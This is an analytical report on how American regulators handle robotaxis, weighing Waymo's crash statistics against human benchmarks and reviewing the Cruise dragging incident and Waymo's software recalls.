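The EU still limits robotaxis to small series, but Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs more than 4,000 of them in American cities. Waymo uses neural networks throughout its driving software. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before the BSI published its audit requirements and four years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, also came out in 2020 but was voluntary. Companies can therefore put neural networks into Level 4 service without AI-specific guidelines, and the crashes and recalls since 2020 are the best evidence on whether they should.

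### Permits, self-certification and crash reports

Waymo's Jaguar cars have steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they could meet federal standards written for human drivers. Those standards don't cover the driving software, and because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal authority had to approve it.

States added their own rules. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Applicants must describe the vehicle's ODD, certify that they have tested the vehicle and give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with it. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge fares. Neither process sets a performance threshold for neural networks. Arizona accepts a written statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk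 condition. Texas did not require state authorisation until a 2025 law introduced the requirement.

California has also required companies to report crashes since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since 2021, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The federal requirement, called the Standing General Order, doesn't oblige companies to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

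The federal changes of 2025 mostly made deployment easier. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so that a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park no longer counted as a crash. It also extended an exemption programme for imported automated vehicles to American-built ones, and announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver. In 2026 it began to update its voluntary guidance and asked for comments on the UN's new rules, but none of its actions in either year limits how often a neural network may fail to detect a pedestrian.

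### Waymo's crash record

The best-known comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The study compares Waymo's reported crashes per mile with a human rate based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and sorts the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

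Waymo applies the same method in its regular updates. The latest update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
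|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises, found an 80% reduction. Waymo has changed its software many times since then, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one good version.

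The types of injury crash differ a lot:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so some are cases where another driver hits a stopped robotaxi, which the robotaxi can do little to prevent. The low number of pedestrian crashes is better evidence about perception, although a planner that drives slowly near people would also lower that number.

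IIHS independently compared automated and human driving for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For Waymo's driverless operation they found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 59% to 75%, counting only random variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

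The estimate is also uncertain because the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. If they had counted 50% more crashes, the reduction would have been 52%. For injury crashes, which leave less room for judgement, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Much of the gap between the two San Francisco figures is probably due to minor collisions, which IIHS includes, and some of it to Waymo's choice of human benchmark.

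### Which human drivers?

To compare a robotaxi with human drivers, researchers have to count the same thing for both. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the human rate must also count vehicles. Counting crashes for the human rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

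Location matters even more. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Within a city, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive:

*B* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *b*ᵢ is the human crash rate in area *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Without the weighting, a fleet that mostly drives downtown would be compared with human drivers in quiet suburbs. The mileage data are annual averages, so the formula can't adjust for time of day.

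The human benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32% that are missing from police records. Without it, human drivers would have had an expected 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, but without the correction the difference between Waymo and the benchmark is about 510 crashes. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but no plausible value would remove Waymo's advantage.

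TechSpot raises another common objection, that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles unimpaired drivers travel. Even if careful drivers crashed at 0.56 times the average rate, as in the example for the UN's "competent and careful" driver, Waymo's rate of 0.18 times the average would still be much lower.

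Relying on company data is a limited problem. Companies must report injury crashes by law, and NHTSA can act against those that don't. Waymo publishes the ID numbers of its crash reports so that others can repeat the analysis. It supplies its mileage voluntarily, but if it had overstated the mileage by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 80%. The classification of serious injuries is less reliable, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm each one and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. Three more confirmed cases would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

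The human benchmark covers only surface streets, and the five areas get almost no snow, so the results don't show how Waymo would compare with human drivers on a freeway or in a snowstorm. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also cite the use of mapped urban roads as a limitation. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a person behind the wheel in Denver, which gets a lot of snow.

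### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to say anything about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Let *F* be the probability of a death in any given mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *F*, the fleet must drive far enough that a death-free record would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were *F*:

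*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of this requirement, but they weren't free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The robotaxi wasn't to blame, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a blameless driver couldn't have prevented. If one such death is counted, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. If two are counted, it rises to about 578 million.

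These figures also depend on the benchmark death rate. By 2024 the American rate had risen to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the first requirement to 250 million miles. The national rate includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven little, so neither value is a precise benchmark for a city taxi.

It takes much longer to prove a modest improvement. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet whose death rate was 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it was safer. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need 55 years. CleanTechnica (2025) made a similar point when Waymo had driven 96 million miles, since human drivers cause only about one death over that distance.

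A large improvement would show much sooner. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 578 million miles would be 1.3. There would be an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths, which would be few enough to show that Waymo's rate was below the human one. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. This calculation treats all its software versions as one system.

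No company could have collected this evidence without first putting a large fleet on the road, so requiring it beforehand would have effectively banned large fleets.

### Dangers that a crash rate doesn't measure

A crash rate is an average over the situations a fleet has met, so a low rate over the past few years does not guarantee that the fleet will perform safely in the next earthquake or wildfire. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Such stoppages hardly affect injury statistics, but they could cause serious harm if they held up an ambulance.

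Crash rates are even less informative about resistance to deliberate attacks. The expected number of crashes from attacks on a fleet's cameras is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt causes a crash. If nobody tries, the expected number is zero, even for a network that every printed sticker would fool. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with both very good and very poor resistance. Evidence on the probability that an attack succeeds has to come from testers who attack the vehicle on purpose. Neither the state permits nor the federal crash reports require such testing.

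### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated robotaxis in San Francisco under the same kinds of state permit as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still struck the pedestrian, then stopped. It then drove towards the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about six metres and causing further injuries.

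The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected the person under the car. It then moved the car out of the traffic, as designers often want a Level 4 vehicle to do after a crash. Both perception and the fallback response had failed. None of the three requirements in the German trial audit would have revealed this, because a network can classify signs perfectly in the rain and still fail to detect a person under the car. A general requirement for a minimal risk condition might even have encouraged the manoeuvre, since SAE International's example of a good fallback is parking on the shoulder.

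A more specific requirement could have caught the problem. It would have required a vehicle that hit a person to stay where it was until someone confirmed that it could move safely, and a tester could have checked this with a dummy. But someone would have had to think of the scenario first, which was much harder before October 2023.

Cruise could easily find the cause from the car's camera footage, but getting the information to the authorities was a problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at first, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report. By then it had recalled 950 vehicles and changed their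 software so that they would stay still after such a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's crash data had already given cause for concern. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reported that Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles under its pilot permit and 63.9 under its deployment permit, against 14.1 for Waymo. Many of these crashes were minor, and Cruise's rates were based on only about 750,000 miles. Still, they were more than four times Waymo's rate in the same city and well above the human benchmark. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission had allowed both companies to expand their paid services.

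Cruise had meanwhile published its own benchmark, based on human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and called it the best available. Ride-hail drivers are a reasonable comparison because they work on the same busy streets as robotaxis. But Cruise had an interest in the result, and no regulator had set a benchmark for it to use.

### Waymo's recalls

A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company can install across its fleet within days or weeks. Two early recalls followed collisions in Phoenix. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted its path. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in an alley because the software had underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would cause. Waymo discovered both faults from the crashes and updated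 the software.

A written requirement would probably have caught the second fault, since a test with poles beside a narrow road is simple and obvious. The fault involving the towed pickup would have been harder to catch, because a catalogue of scenarios might include towed vehicles but perhaps not one facing backwards at that angle. The second collision also shows how quickly an error can recur when every car runs the same software.

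The school-bus recall is more troubling because a written rule already existed. American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and cameras on buses in Austin recorded similar violations. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA began an investigation in October, and Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

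The update apparently didn't solve the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate. By NHTSA's count, most of the identified incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. For example, if 60 of 100 incidents came after the update, but Waymo drove three times as many miles in that period as before, the rate fell by half. NHTSA has not published the total, so the public can't do this calculation. Even at a lower rate, each vehicle that passes a stopped school bus breaks the law, and a child may be crossing in front of the bus.

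It is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and chose the wrong manoeuvre, but a test wouldn't need to distinguish the two. An authority could require the car to stop in 299 out of 299 approaches to a bus, from both directions and in different light, with the stop arm partly hidden in some runs. This test would very likely have revealed a frequent error before release. Repeating it after the update would have shown whether the repair worked, so that schools and other drivers didn't have to find out.

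Crash statistics did not reveal this problem in advance. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions with school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A fleet can have a very low injury rate and still repeatedly drive in ways that would be unacceptable from a human driver.

Freeway roadworks led to further recalls in 2026. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs announcing closed ramps. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November after 11 had entered closed freeway lanes. The weakness seems to be generalisation, because the layout of cones and signs varies between sites. A requirement to obey lane closures would be easy to write but hard to test completely.

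Waymo had no final repair in November, so it kept the cars off freeways. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) protects people immediately and doesn't depend on retraining a network. ISO/PAS 8800 would allow the same remedy for a shuttle that can't detect pedestrians on unlit streets.

On the same day, Waymo recalled the whole fleet for a second fault, in which cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Here too the rule already existed, and a test in which an officer holds the car for a minute or two could have exposed at least the simpler cases.

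### Two readings of the American record

Supporters of early deployment can argue that it prevented injuries. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by the end of 2024, when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. If its safety advantage was as large then as it is now, waiting for that document would have meant about 155 more injury crashes, or about 95 without the correction for missing police reports. The authorities could also act when things went wrong. California stopped Cruise within about three weeks, and NHTSA's investigations led to repairs. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach in 2016, with pilot projects, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in. The UN regulations now require monitoring by manufacturers.

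The argument's main weakness is that it judges the policy by the company that did best. The same permits let Cruise onto the same streets. Nobody outside Waymo knew for certain in 2020 that Waymo would turn out well. Waymo based its decision to launch on its own safety framework and safety case, and it says that the safety case, rather than its crash statistics, determines whether the system is "safe enough". Waymo chose the criteria in that safety case, and a different company could choose weaker ones.

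The public knows little about crash rates at companies other than Waymo. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but it couldn't calculate their rates because it had no mileage for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. At Waymo, for example, intersection crashes make up 8% of injury crashes, compared with an expected 39% for human drivers. But the mix doesn't show how often a company's vehicles crash, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

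The critics have the stronger argument about information. IIHS, which considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, also says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Regulators could fix this part of the problem easily, without agreeing on how to test a neural network. NHTSA could require every operator to report its driverless miles by city and road type, and publish the number of incidents before and after each recall.
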